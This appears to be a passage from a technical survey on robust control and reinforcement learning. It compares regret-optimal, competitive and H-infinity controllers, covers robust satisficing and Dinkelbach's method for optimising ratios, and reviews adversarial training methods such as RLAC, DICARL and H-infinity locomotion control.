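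According to *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments* (2020), the clairvoyant and regret-optimal actions both equal the average-case action plus a weighted sum of disturbances, future ones for the clairvoyant action and past ones for the regret-optimal action. The regret-optimal controller therefore needs memory, so no constant K can reproduce it. For the one-number system, the smallest possible regret is 1.37, compared with 1.48 for the best constant K.

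| Controller | Nominal cost | Squared gain | Regret | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 | 2.62 | 3.62 |
| K = 0.816 | 1.725 | 2.50 | 1.54 | 5.95 |
| K = 0.884 | 1.806 | 2.28 | 1.49 | 7.16 |
| Regret-optimal | 1.818 | 2.37 | 1.37 | 7.85 |
| K = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 |

The regret-optimal controller has a lower nominal cost than K = 1 and a smaller gain than K = 0.618, which fits Sabag and colleagues' description of it as a compromise between average-case and H-infinity control. However, the minimax controller with K = 0.884 has a slightly lower nominal cost and a slightly smaller squared gain than the regret-optimal controller. For a designer who cares about those two measures, tuning η works at least as well here.

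Regret has the advantage of not needing an η. It is also less conservative than H-infinity control when some disturbances are easy to handle and others are not, because it still requires low cost on the easy ones. The choice of benchmark is less clear when the controller has only partial measurements, since what it learns depends on its own earlier actions. *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control* (2020) uses the noncausal controller with the best average cost as the benchmark. *Safe Control with Minimal Regret* (2022) adds safety constraints and computes both the clairvoyant and the causal controller by convex optimisation.

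### Cost divided by the clairvoyant cost

Competitive control uses the same benchmark but divides by it:

competitive ratio = sup over w of controller's cost / clairvoyant cost

Here the controller's cost is divided by the clairvoyant cost instead of the disturbance energy. A ratio of 2 means that, whatever the disturbance, the controller's cost is at most twice the lowest cost any controller could have achieved. Computer scientists have long used this kind of comparison to judge algorithms that receive their input piece by piece.

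*Competitive Control* (Goel and Hassibi, 2021) turns the problem into H-infinity control of a system with twice as many state variables. It constructs an artificial disturbance w′ whose energy equals the clairvoyant cost of the real disturbance w. Each value of w′ depends only on past values of w, so the controller can compute it in real time. The competitive ratio then becomes an ordinary ratio of cost to disturbance energy, and the designer can use the standard Riccati equation to search for the smallest achievable level. Sabag and colleagues later removed the search by showing that the best ratio is 1 plus the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that the designer can compute directly.

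In the one-number system, the controller with K = 1 has a competitive ratio of 10, because its cost under an alternating push is 2 when 0.2 was possible. The controller with K = 0.618 has a cost 3.618 times the clairvoyant cost at every frequency. No controller has a lower ratio. Sabag and colleagues prove that the average-case controller has the best competitive ratio in every system with one state variable and one input, so the competitive criterion adds no attenuation in such systems.

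In larger systems, optimising the competitive ratio does change the controller. This ratio is the controller's worst-case cost relative to that of a clairvoyant controller, which knows all disturbances in advance. Goel and Hassibi tested their controller on a linear model of a Boeing 747 in level flight. Its competitive ratio was 1.77, compared with 2.8 for average-case control and up to 43.3 for H-infinity control. Under random noise, its cost was almost as low as the average-case controller's. Under the constant disturbance most favourable to it, it matched the clairvoyant controller, while average-case control had a much higher cost. Under a constant disturbance chosen to be unfavourable to it, it had the highest cost of the controllers tested, though still within the guaranteed 1.77 times the clairvoyant controller's cost.

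Goel and Hassibi also simulated an inverted pendulum, recomputing a linear model at each step. When the mean of the noise varied over time, the average-case controller's cost was about three times the competitive controller's, and the H-infinity controller's was orders of magnitude higher. The competitive controller even outperformed the average-case controller under zero-mean random noise, which the average-case controller is designed for. They suggest that the competitive controller may adapt better to nonlinear motion, but they did not test this explanation. The guarantee covers only linear systems.

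### How large the differences become

Sabag and colleagues compared four types of controller on six standard test systems. These are the results for the system labelled HE1:

| Controller | Average cost | Squared gain | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | 1.09 | 311 | 3.46 |
| Competitive | 1.15 | 279 | 3.13 |
| Regret-optimal | 71.9 | 161 | 64,000 |
| H-infinity | 131 | 131 | 119,000 |

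Minimising the squared gain cuts it by 58% but makes the average cost 120 times higher. The H-infinity controller does as badly under ordinary noise as under the worst disturbance. Its frequency response is flat, so its average cost equals its peak, as with K = 1 in the one-number system.

Regret-optimal control avoids only part of this loss. Its average cost was lower than that of H-infinity control in five of the six systems, but in those five it was still 13 to 66 times that of average-case control. The competitive controller stayed much closer to average-case performance, partly by giving up attenuation. In four of the six systems, its squared gain was larger than that of the average-case controller, which is not designed to limit the gain. A designer who needs the small-gain guarantee against model errors therefore cannot rely on a good competitive ratio.

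These comparisons make H-infinity control look worse than it need be, since they use the controller with the smallest possible gain. The last reduction in gain can sacrifice the most nominal performance, as in the one-number system, so a designer may stop earlier. The possible benefit also varies greatly between systems. In the system labelled AGS, the H-infinity controller lowered the squared gain only from 669,000 to 668,000 and lost almost no nominal performance. Even the clairvoyant controller has a squared gain of 668,000 there, so no further reduction was possible.

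### Missing a target by as little as possible

Robust satisficing comes from operations research and starts from a cost target. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, consider a decision x whose cost depends on an uncertain quantity, such as next week's demand. The designer has an estimated probability distribution, usually taken from past data, and names an acceptable expected cost τ. The method looks for the decision with the smallest k such that

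expected cost under P − τ ≤ k × distance from P to the estimate, for every distribution P

A decision's fragility is the smallest k that works for it. It is again a largest ratio, here the amount by which the cost exceeds the target divided by the size of the model error. Long and colleagues mostly measure that error by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the estimate is exactly right, the distance is zero, so the cost must meet the target. H-infinity control does not limit nominal cost in this way.

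The inequality has the same form as the storage-function bound, with τ in place of the allowance for the initial state. Kim and Yang, whose adversary is penalised for distorting the noise distribution, similarly prove that the worst-case cost is at most the penalty weight times the squared distance, plus a constant. They fix the weight and minimise the constant, while Long and colleagues do the opposite.

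The same approach works on the trade-off curve of the one-number system. A designer willing to accept a 5% higher nominal cost would set a target of 1.70 and find the smallest gain that meets it. This gives K = 0.79 and a squared gain of 2.60, which is 28% less than at the nominal optimum. Most people would find it easier to choose the 5% than a value of η.

The usual alternative, robust optimisation, minimises the worst cost over all distributions within a chosen radius of the estimate. The radius affects the solution in these problems, whereas the size of the adversary's budget does not affect the best controller in a linear system starting from rest. Long and colleagues give an example with many shops, where stocking a unit in advance costs 1 and an emergency delivery costs 2. If the total demand considered is small, robust optimisation stocks nothing, because the worst-case demand always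 appears at a shop without stock. Robust satisficing also counts larger demands, in proportion to their size, and always stocks something.

In a simulation with 20 shops and only five past records of demand, robust satisficing had lower costs than robust optimisation, both on average and in the worst tenth of cases. The comparison covered a range of targets and radii, so a poor choice of radius does not explain the result. When Long and colleagues enlarged the range of possible demand, the best radius changed a great deal, but the best target, as a percentage of the estimated optimum, barely changed. They leave open the possibility that robust optimisation would do better on other problems. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to decisions that depend on a prediction.

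*Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities. The designer sets a target return, which the policy must reach in the estimated model. The method describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action. Visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Errors in the transition probabilities upset this balance, and the method minimises how large the imbalance can be per unit of error. This guarantee is less direct than that of Long and colleagues, because it limits the imbalance rather than the lost return.

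On the river swim benchmark, Ruan and colleagues computed policies from the true probabilities and tested them on distorted ones. The ordinary optimal policy had a predicted return of 58.6, and its median return was 4.4 lower than predicted. The robust satisficing policy, with a target of 90% of that optimum, had a predicted return of 52.7 and a median 0.9 higher. A robust MDP with a small uncertainty set had a predicted return of only 38.6 and a median 15.6 higher. All three policies earned a median of about 54, so the advantage of robust satisficing in this test was a more accurate forecast. In a separate test with policies computed from small samples, robust satisficing usually also gave better returns, both on average and in bad cases.

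The method takes more computation than a standard robust MDP. For a problem with 17 states and 17 actions, a commercial solver needed 552 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for a standard robust MDP. A specialized algorithm reduced the time to 9 seconds, but it assumes finitely many states and actions. Ruan and colleagues leave continuous problems, such as balancing a pole, to future work.

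## How can an algorithm optimise a ratio?

H-infinity control, competitive control and robust satisficing all optimise a ratio, but most reinforcement learning algorithms optimise a sum of costs over time. Lee and Lee divide one such sum by another. The numerator is J1, the expected discounted cost, and the denominator is the expected discounted squared size of the disturbance:

J2 = E[w(0)² + γw(1)² + γ²w(2)² + …]

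The controller tries to lower J1/J2 and the adversary tries to raise it. Existing algorithms can estimate J1 and J2 separately, and how each changes with a policy's parameters, but combining the estimates for J1 with those for J2 is difficult.

### The gradient of a ratio

The gradient of J1, written ∇J1, lists how fast J1 changes with each parameter of a policy. By the quotient rule, the gradient of the ratio is

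∇(J1/J2) = (1/J2) × (∇J1 − (J1/J2) ∇J2)

The factor 1/J2 is positive, so it affects the length of a step but not its direction. The step has the same direction as one for the penalised objective J1 − λJ2 with λ equal to the current ratio. Optimising the ratio therefore amounts to penalising disturbance energy with a weight that is reset to the current ratio at every step.

For example, suppose the cost J1 is 4 and the energy J2 is 2, so the ratio is 2. If the adversary can add 0.03 to the cost by adding 0.01 to the energy, it should, because 0.03 is more than 2 × 0.01 and the ratio rises to 2.005. If the same extra cost takes 0.02 of energy, the ratio falls to 1.995. Extra energy helps the adversary only if it adds more than 2 units of cost per unit of energy, which is the current ratio. With a fixed weight of 1 on energy, the adversary would accept both changes, and with a fixed weight of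 4 it would accept neither.

During training, an algorithm has only estimates of J1 and J2. Lee and Lee did not use the quotient rule directly because its gradient estimate is sensitive to the relative sizes of J1 and J2 and therefore hard to compute stably. The factor 1/J2 is probably part of the problem. If J2 falls from 1 to 0.01 and the bracket stays the same, the gradient becomes 100 times larger. Tian and Yang (2026) maximise reward per unit of time in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* and drop the corresponding factor. They argue that it matters little in practice because modern optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients.

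Another option is to take the logarithm of the ratio, which turns the division into a subtraction:

ln(J1/J2) = ln J1 − ln J2

The gradient of log(J1/J2) is ∇J1/J1 − ∇J2/J2, which compares percentage changes in J1 and J2. In the example, the first change raises the cost by 0.75% and the energy by 0.5%, so the adversary gains. The second raises the energy by 1%, so the adversary loses. Multiplying this gradient by J1 gives the bracket in the quotient rule, so with exact gradients the logarithm changes only the length of the step, not its direction.

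Taking the logarithm also preserves each player's best response to a single opponent. Because the logarithm is increasing, the controller that minimises the ratio against a given adversary also minimises its logarithm, and the same holds for the adversary's maximum. This stops being true when a player averages over several opponents. Suppose one controller has ratios of 1 and 9 against two adversaries, while another has a ratio of 4 against both. The second has the lower average ratio, 4 instead of 5, but the first has the lower average logarithm.

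Both J1 and J2 must be positive for the logarithm to be defined. J2 is positive whenever the adversary applies a nonzero disturbance. J1 is positive if the stage cost is never negative and is not always zero. The quadratic costs in Lee and Lee's experiments meet this condition, but costs that can have either sign do not.

### Dinkelbach's method

A gradient method changes the weight at every step. Dinkelbach (1967), in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, gave an algorithm that keeps the weight fixed until it has solved the whole difference problem. To minimise a ratio N/D with a positive denominator, it works as follows:

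1. Choose any starting point and set λ to its ratio.
2. Find the point that minimises N − λD.
3. Set λ to the ratio at that point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the minimum in step 2 is zero.

At the current point, N − λD is zero by the choice of λ. If another point makes the difference negative, then N is less than λD there, so that point has a lower ratio. If no point makes it negative, no point has a ratio below λ, and the search is finished.

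The nominal cost of the one-number system is itself a ratio, (1 + K²)/(K(2 − K)), so it can serve as an example. The difference to minimise is 1 + K² − λK(2 − K), a quadratic in K whose minimum is at K = λ/(1 + λ). Starting from K = 1, where the ratio is 2, the method gives these results:

| Round | Weight λ | Best K | Minimum difference | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6667 | −0.333 | 1.625 |
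| 2 | 1.625 | 0.6190 | −0.00595 | 1.618037 |
| 3 | 1.618037 | 0.6180 | −0.0000027 | 1.618034 |

Three rounds recover the average-case optimum, K = 0.618, to at least six digits. This speed is typical. *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm* shows that convergence is superlinear, meaning that each round removes a larger share of the remaining error than the last. Near the solution it is often quadratic, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles each round. The method is Newton's method for finding the weight λ at which the minimum difference is zero. The minimum difference falls at a rate of D as λ rises, so extrapolating to zero along a straight line gives exactly N/D.

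Ma, Liu and Xia (2025) review the method's requirements in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. The method can start from any weight, but the denominator must keep the same sign everywhere. Their proof of superlinear convergence also assumes that the denominator stays above some positive constant. Disturbance energy has no positive lower bound, since an adversary can make the disturbance arbitrarily weak.

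### The search over η

The search for the best attenuation level in H-infinity control has the same structure, with λ = η² as the weight and a game as the difference problem. In *Fractional Programming*, Frenk and Schaible likewise use a parameter to analyse min-max fractional programs, which minimise the largest of several ratios.

Following Dinkelbach's idea, the designer could reset λ to the squared gain of the controller just found. For the one-number system, starting from λ = 10, the successive squared gains are 3.25, 2.56, 2.30, 2.18 and 2.11, approaching the minimum of 2. Convergence is much slower than in the previous example, and each later round removes only about a third of the remaining error. When the system starts from rest, the value of the game is either zero or infinite, so it doesn't show how far λ is from the best level. Designers do better with bisection, which halves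 the interval between a level that works and one that fails.

Fixing the adversary's energy at one unit would make the value finite, but the value would then equal the squared gain minus λ, and minimising that over controllers is the original problem.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

DDPG's critic learns from a Bellman equation, which links the future cost from one state to the future cost from the next. The equation holds because past costs add the same amount to every option and so do not affect which is best.

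When the objective is a ratio, the best choice can depend on the past as well as the current state. Suppose an adversary wants to maximise the ratio of cost to energy and has two ways to finish an episode. Ignoring discounting, the first adds a cost of 6 and an energy of 2, and the second adds a cost of 10 and an energy of 5. At the start of an episode, the first is better because its ratio is 3 and the second's is 2. But if the system is in the same state after the episode has accumulated a cost of 1 and an energy of 5, the first gives 7/7 = 1 and the second gives 11/10 = 1.1, so the second is better.

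Fixing the weight λ removes this dependence. The adversary's score at each step becomes c − λw², and its total score is the sum of these. The choice between the two options then depends on the rest of the problem only through λ. The first is worth 6 − 2λ and the second 10 − 5λ, so the first is better whenever λ is above 4/3, whatever happened earlier.

Averaging the ratios of individual steps or episodes is a different objective from taking the ratio of the averages. If two episodes each have a cost of 10 and their disturbance energies are 1 and 9, the ratio of the averages is 2, while the average of the ratios is about 5.6. The episode with little disturbance dominates the second figure.

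*Fractional Deep Reinforcement Learning for Age-Minimal Mobile Edge Computing* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tested the two objectives on a scheduling problem. Mobile devices decide when to start a computing task and which nearby server should run it, to keep the latest result as fresh as possible on average. With tight deadlines, the paper's method reduced the average age of results by 57.6% compared with one that averaged the ratios. Not all of that reduction came from the objective, because the paper's method also chose how long to wait between tasks and the other did not.

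### Reinforcement learning with a ratio

Operations researchers studied ratio objectives for scheduling maintenance as early as the 1960s. In *Markov Decision Processes with Fractional Costs*, Ren and Krogh (2005) adapted standard tools, including policy iteration, linear programming and Q-learning, to minimise the ratio of two long-run averages in a decision process with finitely many states and actions. Their results assume ergodicity, roughly, that long-run averages do not depend on the starting state.

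Jin and colleagues combine Q-learning with Dinkelbach's method. An inner loop fixes λ and learns the policy that minimises the expected value of the numerator's cost minus λ times the denominator's cost. An outer loop then sets λ to the ratio that this policy achieves.

Learning never solves the inner problem exactly, so Dinkelbach's original proof does not apply. Jin and colleagues show that an approximate solution is enough if its error is less than a fixed fraction α of the remaining difference. The inner loop can therefore be inaccurate at first but must become more accurate as λ approaches its best value. Each round multiplies the error in λ by a factor that tends towards α, so λ still converges, though more slowly than with the exact method. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions. For continuous actions, they use DDPG and give no convergence guarantee. In the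 experiment that tracked convergence, they updated λ every 50 episodes.

The two loops can also run together. In *Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Aware Markov Decision Processes*, Suttle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a two-timescale scheme, which updates two sets of quantities at once, one much more slowly than the other. They proved that their version of Q-learning finds the best ratio of long-run reward to long-run cost when it can store a separate value for every state-action pair. They also proved that an actor-critic method with a linear critic converges, but not that it converges to the best policy.

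Ma and colleagues maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is the average reward divided by its standard deviation. They alternate between solving a difference problem and resetting the weight, and they prove that the ratio rises each time until it reaches the global optimum. They also had to deal with the variance, which is not a sum of independent step costs either. The cost-to-disturbance ratio avoids that complication because J1 and J2 are both discounted sums. In *A Rigorous Risk-aware Linear Approach to Extended Markov Ratio Decision Processes*, Zadorojniy, Osogami and Davidovich give an efficient exact algorithm for a broader class of ratio problems that includes risk, provided that a monotonicity assumption holds.

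Tian and Yang apply the idea to language-model agents that write machine learning programs. Some programs take much longer to run than others, so the method subtracts from each program's score its running time multiplied by an estimated reward rate. Measuring the current policy's rate before every update would take a lot of computation, so they use stored attempts to estimate the rate of a policy that always picks the best option at the current λ. With the same time budget as ordinary reinforcement learning, their method scored 19.2% higher on average across 20 of 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning engineering. On NanoGPT, which involves training a small language model, the margin was 85.7%.

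They also calculate how much an inaccurate weight matters, for a simplified problem in which actions do not affect later states. Suppose every estimate of the rate is within a factor of 1.1 of the correct value, and the slowest action takes five times as long as the fastest. The weight then settles between 55% and 110% of the best possible rate. If the slowest action takes eleven times as long, the lower limit drops to zero. Disturbance energy can easily vary by more than a factor of eleven during training, so a bound of this kind would guarantee little about J1/J2.

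All these methods optimise a single objective, whereas one player lowers J1/J2 and another raises it. The closest result for several players is in *Asynchronous Fractional Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Age-Minimal Mobile Edge Computing* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2024). Each device minimises its own ratio, with its own weight, while competing with the others for the servers. For fixed weights, the devices play an ordinary game. The algorithm approximately solves this game, then updates the weights. Jin and colleagues interpret this as an inexact Newton step and give conditions under which it converges to a Nash equilibrium, where no device can improve its ratio by changing only its own policy. The guarantee holds only if the search starts close enough to the equilibrium.

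### An adversary with no reason to choose a size

In a linear system starting from rest, the ratio does not depend on the disturbance's size, which leaves a gap in what the adversary can learn. With K = 0.5 in the one-number system, a constant push of w has a long-run cost of 5w² per step and an energy of w². The derivatives with respect to w are 10w and 2w, and the quotient rule gives

10w − 5 × 2w = 0

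The gradient of the ratio with respect to the disturbance's size is zero at every size, so the adversary can learn when and in which direction to push, but not how hard. The size then depends on incidental things such as the network's random starting parameters, the exploration noise and the force limit.

This is harmless in a linear system, but it could matter a lot for a pole on a cart. If the pushes are small, the controller gets little practice near the end of the rail or at large angles. The ratio does depend on the size of the push there, but not always in a helpful way. Once a push is strong enough to topple the pole, pushing harder adds energy but little further cost, so the ratio favours the weakest push that topples it.

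### An adversary that stops pushing

The opposite problem arises when the system doesn't start from rest. Take the one-number system with K = 1 and x(0) = 1. The first step costs 2 whatever the adversary does, and each push then adds twice its square. For a total disturbance energy of E, the cost is 2 + 2E, so

cost / disturbance energy = 2 + 2/E

The ratio is 2.02 at E = 100, 4 at E = 1 and 202 at E = 0.01. Each extra unit of energy adds 2 to the cost, which is always less than the current ratio, so the adversary raises the ratio by pushing less. An adversary that maximised this ratio would stop pushing, and the controller would train without disturbances, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Taking the logarithm doesn't help, because −ln J2 also grows without limit as J2 approaches zero.

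This conflicts somewhat with the condition that J1 must be positive, which the logarithm requires. Lee and Lee note that their random starting states generally make the accumulated cost nonzero, but a cost that remains without any disturbance also makes the ratio diverge.

In Lee and Lee's experiments, every component of the starting state lies between −0.01 and 0.01, which makes the problem much milder. If x(0) had that distribution in the one-number system with K = 1, the ratio would be only 2.007 at E = 0.01. The divergence would matter only for extremely weak disturbances, although an adversary already that weak would still gain by becoming weaker. Lee and Lee also add a constant to the denominators in their update to keep them away from zero.

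Control theory avoids the divergence by starting the system from rest or by subtracting a term for the initial state from the cost, as in the dissipation inequality. For K = 1, that term is 2x(0)², and the ratio after subtraction is 2 at every E.

Subtracting the cost of an undisturbed run from the same starting state has the same effect for K = 1, but not in general. With K = 0.5 and x(0) = 1, the undisturbed cost is 1.67. A single push of w at the first step, in the same direction as the state, raises the cost by 1.67w + 1.67w². Dividing by w² gives 18 for a push of 0.1 and 168 for a push of 0.01, so the ratio still diverges as the push shrinks. Subtracting the storage function's allowance of 2.5 instead keeps the ratio at or below 5 for every disturbance. To use this correction, a learning algorithm would have to learn a storage function for a controller that is still changing.

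## How did earlier reinforcement learning methods control the ratio of cost to disturbance?

Before anyone trained a deep controller on the ratio itself, reinforcement learning researchers used the attenuation level η from H-infinity control. Some penalized the adversary by η² for each unit of disturbance energy. Others required the controller's cost to stay below a multiple of the disturbance's size.

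### A value function with an adversary in it

Morimoto and Doya brought the H-infinity game into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000) and published a longer journal version in 2005. They use rewards instead of costs and add η²w² to the controller's reward at every moment. The adversary tries to minimize the total reward, so the added term penalizes its disturbances.

The controller and the adversary learn from the same critic. Each adds random noise to its output, then compares the result with the critic's prediction. If the result is better for the controller than predicted, the controller shifts its policy towards the noise it just added, and the adversary shifts its policy away from its own noise. If the result is worse, they do the opposite.

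When the designer knows how the motor and the disturbance enter the equations of motion, the players can skip this trial and error. The best action and the worst disturbance then follow from the slope V′ of the value function:

u = gV′ / (2R) and w = −hV′ / (2η²)

Here R is the weight on squared action in the cost, and g and h describe how the action and the disturbance affect the state. As in the linear game, the players respond to the same quantity in opposite directions.

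Morimoto and Doya first tested the algorithm on a pendulum near its upright position, with linear equations and η = 2. The Riccati equation gives the exact answer for this problem, so they could check what the algorithm had learned. Learning began from a controller that already kept the pendulum up. The value function converged to the Riccati solution, and the two learned policies came close to the exact ones.

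In the second test, Morimoto and Doya trained a robust controller and an ordinary one to swing up a pendulum that started hanging down, which is a nonlinear problem. The training pendulum had a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, and the ordinary controller needed fewer swings to get it up. When they raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, only the robust controller succeeded. These results illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it, because the paper shows only one run of each controller on each pendulum.

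Morimoto and Doya set η by hand and warn that no suitable policy exists if it is too small. For the swing-up task they used η = 0.22, which gives a penalty coefficient of 0.048 on squared disturbance, compared with 0.04 on squared action. If the disturbance is a torque on the same joint, a disturbance coefficient below 0.04 would penalize the adversary less for pushing than the controller for cancelling the push. Their coefficient is only slightly above that threshold, and they give no rule for choosing η.

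### A critic that enforces a gain bound

*H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced robust Lyapunov-based actor-critic (RLAC), which made the gain bound a condition on the critic. A Lyapunov function is never negative and shrinks along every path of an undisturbed system, which proves that the system is stable. A storage function extends this idea to systems with disturbances.

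RLAC trains a network L to predict the cost over the next ten steps. With the settings Han and colleagues used, the controller must satisfy

average of L(next state) − L(current state) < average of |w| − 2c

where c is the stage cost. Summing over time, as with the dissipation inequality, gives a total cost of at most half the total disturbance size. The controller's update reduces any violation of the condition, weighted by a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts automatically. It also includes a term that keeps the policy somewhat random, as in soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used successor to DDPG. There is no separate cost to minimise. Meanwhile, the adversary maximises c − |w|.

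The theorem behind RLAC requires the condition to hold for every disturbance up to a certain size. Training checks it only on average, over stored experience with one adversary, so the trained controller has no worst-case guarantee.

Another problem is that the penalty on the adversary is proportional to its force, while the cost in the experiments is a sum of squares. In a linear system, doubling the force quadruples the cost it causes but only doubles the penalty. For a force w, the adversary's score is then a multiple of w² minus a multiple of |w|. This is largest at either zero or full force, so the penalty cannot hold the adversary at a moderate force.

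Han and colleagues tested RLAC on a simulated cart and pole. During training, the adversary's force was at most 5 and the controller's at most 20. In the test, a single push of 80 to 120 at the hundredth step drove the cart away from the centre. They trained ten policies per method and ran 500 episodes at each strength. The pole fell least often under RLAC at every strength, compared with SAC, RARL and two classical controllers that had the full model of the system.

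Han and colleagues then varied the pole's length from 0.2 to 2.0 and the cart's mass from 0.4 to 2.0, after training only at a length of 0.5 and a mass of 1. In most of these combinations, RLAC never dropped the pole. Its total cost was still slightly higher than that of SAC and RARL, because a fall ends the episode and stops the cost from growing. They counted falls because comparing total costs would have favoured controllers that dropped the pole early.

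The tests didn't include a version of RLAC without the adversary or without the gain condition, so they can't show which of the two made the difference.

### A constraint on both players

Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, applied a constraint to the adversary as well. Their concern was the overpowering adversary, especially on systems that are hard to stabilise, such as a double pendulum. In their method, DICARL, both players keep their RARL objectives but pay a penalty for violating

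F(next state) − F(current state) ≤ ½(η²|w| − |r|)

where F is a learned storage function and r is the reward. The level η and the weight on the penalty are both constants that the designer supplies.

DICARL's constraint is meant to stop the adversary from doing too much damage for the force it applies, whereas the adversary in the H-infinity game looks for the disturbance that does the most damage per unit of energy.

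The training procedure departs from the theory. The theorem requires F to lie between two positive multiples of the reward, but F is trained to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. Advantages average about zero, so many are negative. The inequality also limits the size of the reward, which a running robot is supposed to increase. And the only part of the penalty that depends directly on the adversary's own action is −½η²|w|, so as the update is written, the adversary lowers its penalty by pushing harder. The gain bound therefore doesn't apply to the trained policies. It is hard to tell from the equations why the method should work, so the case for it depends on the experiments.

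Zhai and colleagues trained controllers on standard simulated robots and then multiplied the masses of two body parts by factors from 0.1 to 1.9, which gave 100 combinations. A combination counted as a success if the controller failed in fewer than 2% of episodes. The table gives the average number of successes over seven training runs.

| Method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
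|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| Action-robust training | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Randomised masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| DICARL | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

DICARL beat RARL by 3.5 to 4.8 combinations on three of the tasks and by 18 on the hopper, where it still missed the 2% standard in more than 60 combinations. Training with randomised masses had the advantage of including the test conditions. It did best on the single pendulum but worse than training without an adversary on the double pendulum, probably because some random masses make the double pendulum top-heavy and very hard to learn on.

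Zhai and colleagues tested overpowering adversaries more directly in a second experiment, retraining both methods with limits on the adversary's force from 1.3 to 5.8. On both pendulums, RARL's success rate fell rapidly once the limit passed a certain point, while DICARL tolerated stronger adversaries. The limit made little difference on the half-cheetah, which is hard to knock over. On the hopper, both methods' performance varied with no clear pattern. A constraint seems to help most where a disturbance can easily end the episode.

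A DICARL controller also flew a real quadcopter through two racing gates without further training, both with no load and with loads of 63 and 99 grams. The controller's average rotation error was 39% smaller in pitch and 63% smaller in roll than a conventional flight controller's, but 40% larger in yaw. The flights show that the policy transfers to a real machine, but they did not include a RARL controller, so it is unclear how much the constraint contributed.

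### Bounding a walking robot's cost by the force on it

In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained four-legged robots against a network, called the disturber, that pushes the robot's trunk and adapts its pushes to the robot's state. They are a different group from Long, Sim and Zhou, who wrote about robust satisficing. The usual practice is to apply random pushes of up to 30 newtons. When Long, Yu and colleagues raised that limit to 100 newtons from the start, training collapsed. Raising it gradually prevented the collapse but gave a weaker final policy than training against the disturber.

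The cost C is the gap between the highest possible task reward and the reward the robot actually gets for following commands, staying level and keeping its height. The requirement is that, on average,

C ≤ η × force

A robot that has just taken a hard push cannot meet this bound at every step. The version used in training therefore adds V(current state) − V(next state) to the allowed cost, where V is the predicted future cost. A step may exceed the original bound if it takes the robot to a state with lower predicted future cost. The relaxed bound is the dissipation inequality again, with V as the storage function.

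Each round of training makes four changes:

1. The controller improves its ordinary reward plus λ times its margin on the constraint.
2. The disturber increases C − η × force.
3. The weight λ rises if the controller violated the constraint and falls if it had room to spare.
4. The level η moves a tenth of the way towards the ratio of total cost to total force in the latest data.

The last step relieves the designer of choosing η, but the constraint then doesn't hold the robot to a fixed standard. If the controller gets worse, the measured ratio rises, and η moves about two thirds of the way toward it in ten rounds. The constraint therefore resists sudden deterioration. The paper proves that the average cost stays below η times the average force if the inequality holds in every state the robot visits. The proof concerns the disturber the robot trained with, so the bound may fail for other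 patterns of force.

The disturber's update uses only the immediate cost and force, so the disturber has little incentive to learn a series of pushes that raises the cost later. An adversary needs such a series to force a car into a wall.

Dividing by force instead of squared force encourages the disturber to choose moderate pushes, because the tracking cost has an upper limit. Suppose that the tracking error is proportional to the force f. In suitable units, the cost is then 1 − exp(−f²), which levels off once the robot no longer follows its command. Dividing this cost by f² gives a ratio that is largest for the weakest pushes, while dividing by f gives one that peaks near f = 1.1, where the robot loses about 70% of its tracking reward. A moderate push suits the stated aim of bringing the robot to its most unstable but recoverable state. This calculation assumes that the robot tracks perfectly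 when nothing pushes it. If some cost remains at zero force, the ratio also rises for very weak pushes.

To find out which parts of the method matter, Long, Yu and colleagues trained four policies: one with the full method, one without the constraint, one with random pushes instead of the disturber, and one with neither the constraint nor the disturber. They tested all four on stairs, slopes and uneven ground, with 32 runs for each condition.

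Under steady random pushes of up to 100 newtons, the full method's policy followed a command to walk at 1 metre per second at least as well as the policy trained on exactly such pushes. The policy trained without the constraint failed immediately on every terrain. This is strong evidence that training against a disturber fails on this task without some form of regulation, though it doesn't show which form is needed. The description suggests that the disturber was still penalised for its force when the constraint was removed, in which case the penalty alone was not enough.

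The full method also recovered better from sudden shoves of 150 newtons, especially on stairs and uneven ground. In the hardest test, each policy faced a new adversary that had trained against it for 500 rounds. The full method's policy withstood many attacks, while the other three failed at the first. This test comes closer to measuring a worst-case ratio than testing against the original training adversary, although 500 rounds may not be enough to find the worst disturbance.

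The same approach worked for a robot walking on its hind legs. The disturber was limited to 50 newtons in training. In tests with brief shoves of 100 to 150 newtons, the robot fell much less often than one trained on random pushes. The demonstrations on real robots included no competing controller. In them, the four-legged policy crossed stairs and slippery ground while people pulled and kicked the robot, and the two-legged policy kept the robot upright when heavy objects hit it.

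### A penalty weight that adapts

In 2025, Lee and Lee returned to the squared penalty of the H-infinity game. Their robust deep deterministic policy gradient (RDDPG) gives both players the step cost

c − η²w²

RDDPG builds on TD3, a refinement of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the more pessimistic of their estimates, which is the higher one for costs. The penalty is part of the step cost, so the ordinary Bellman equation applies and both players can use the same pair of critics.

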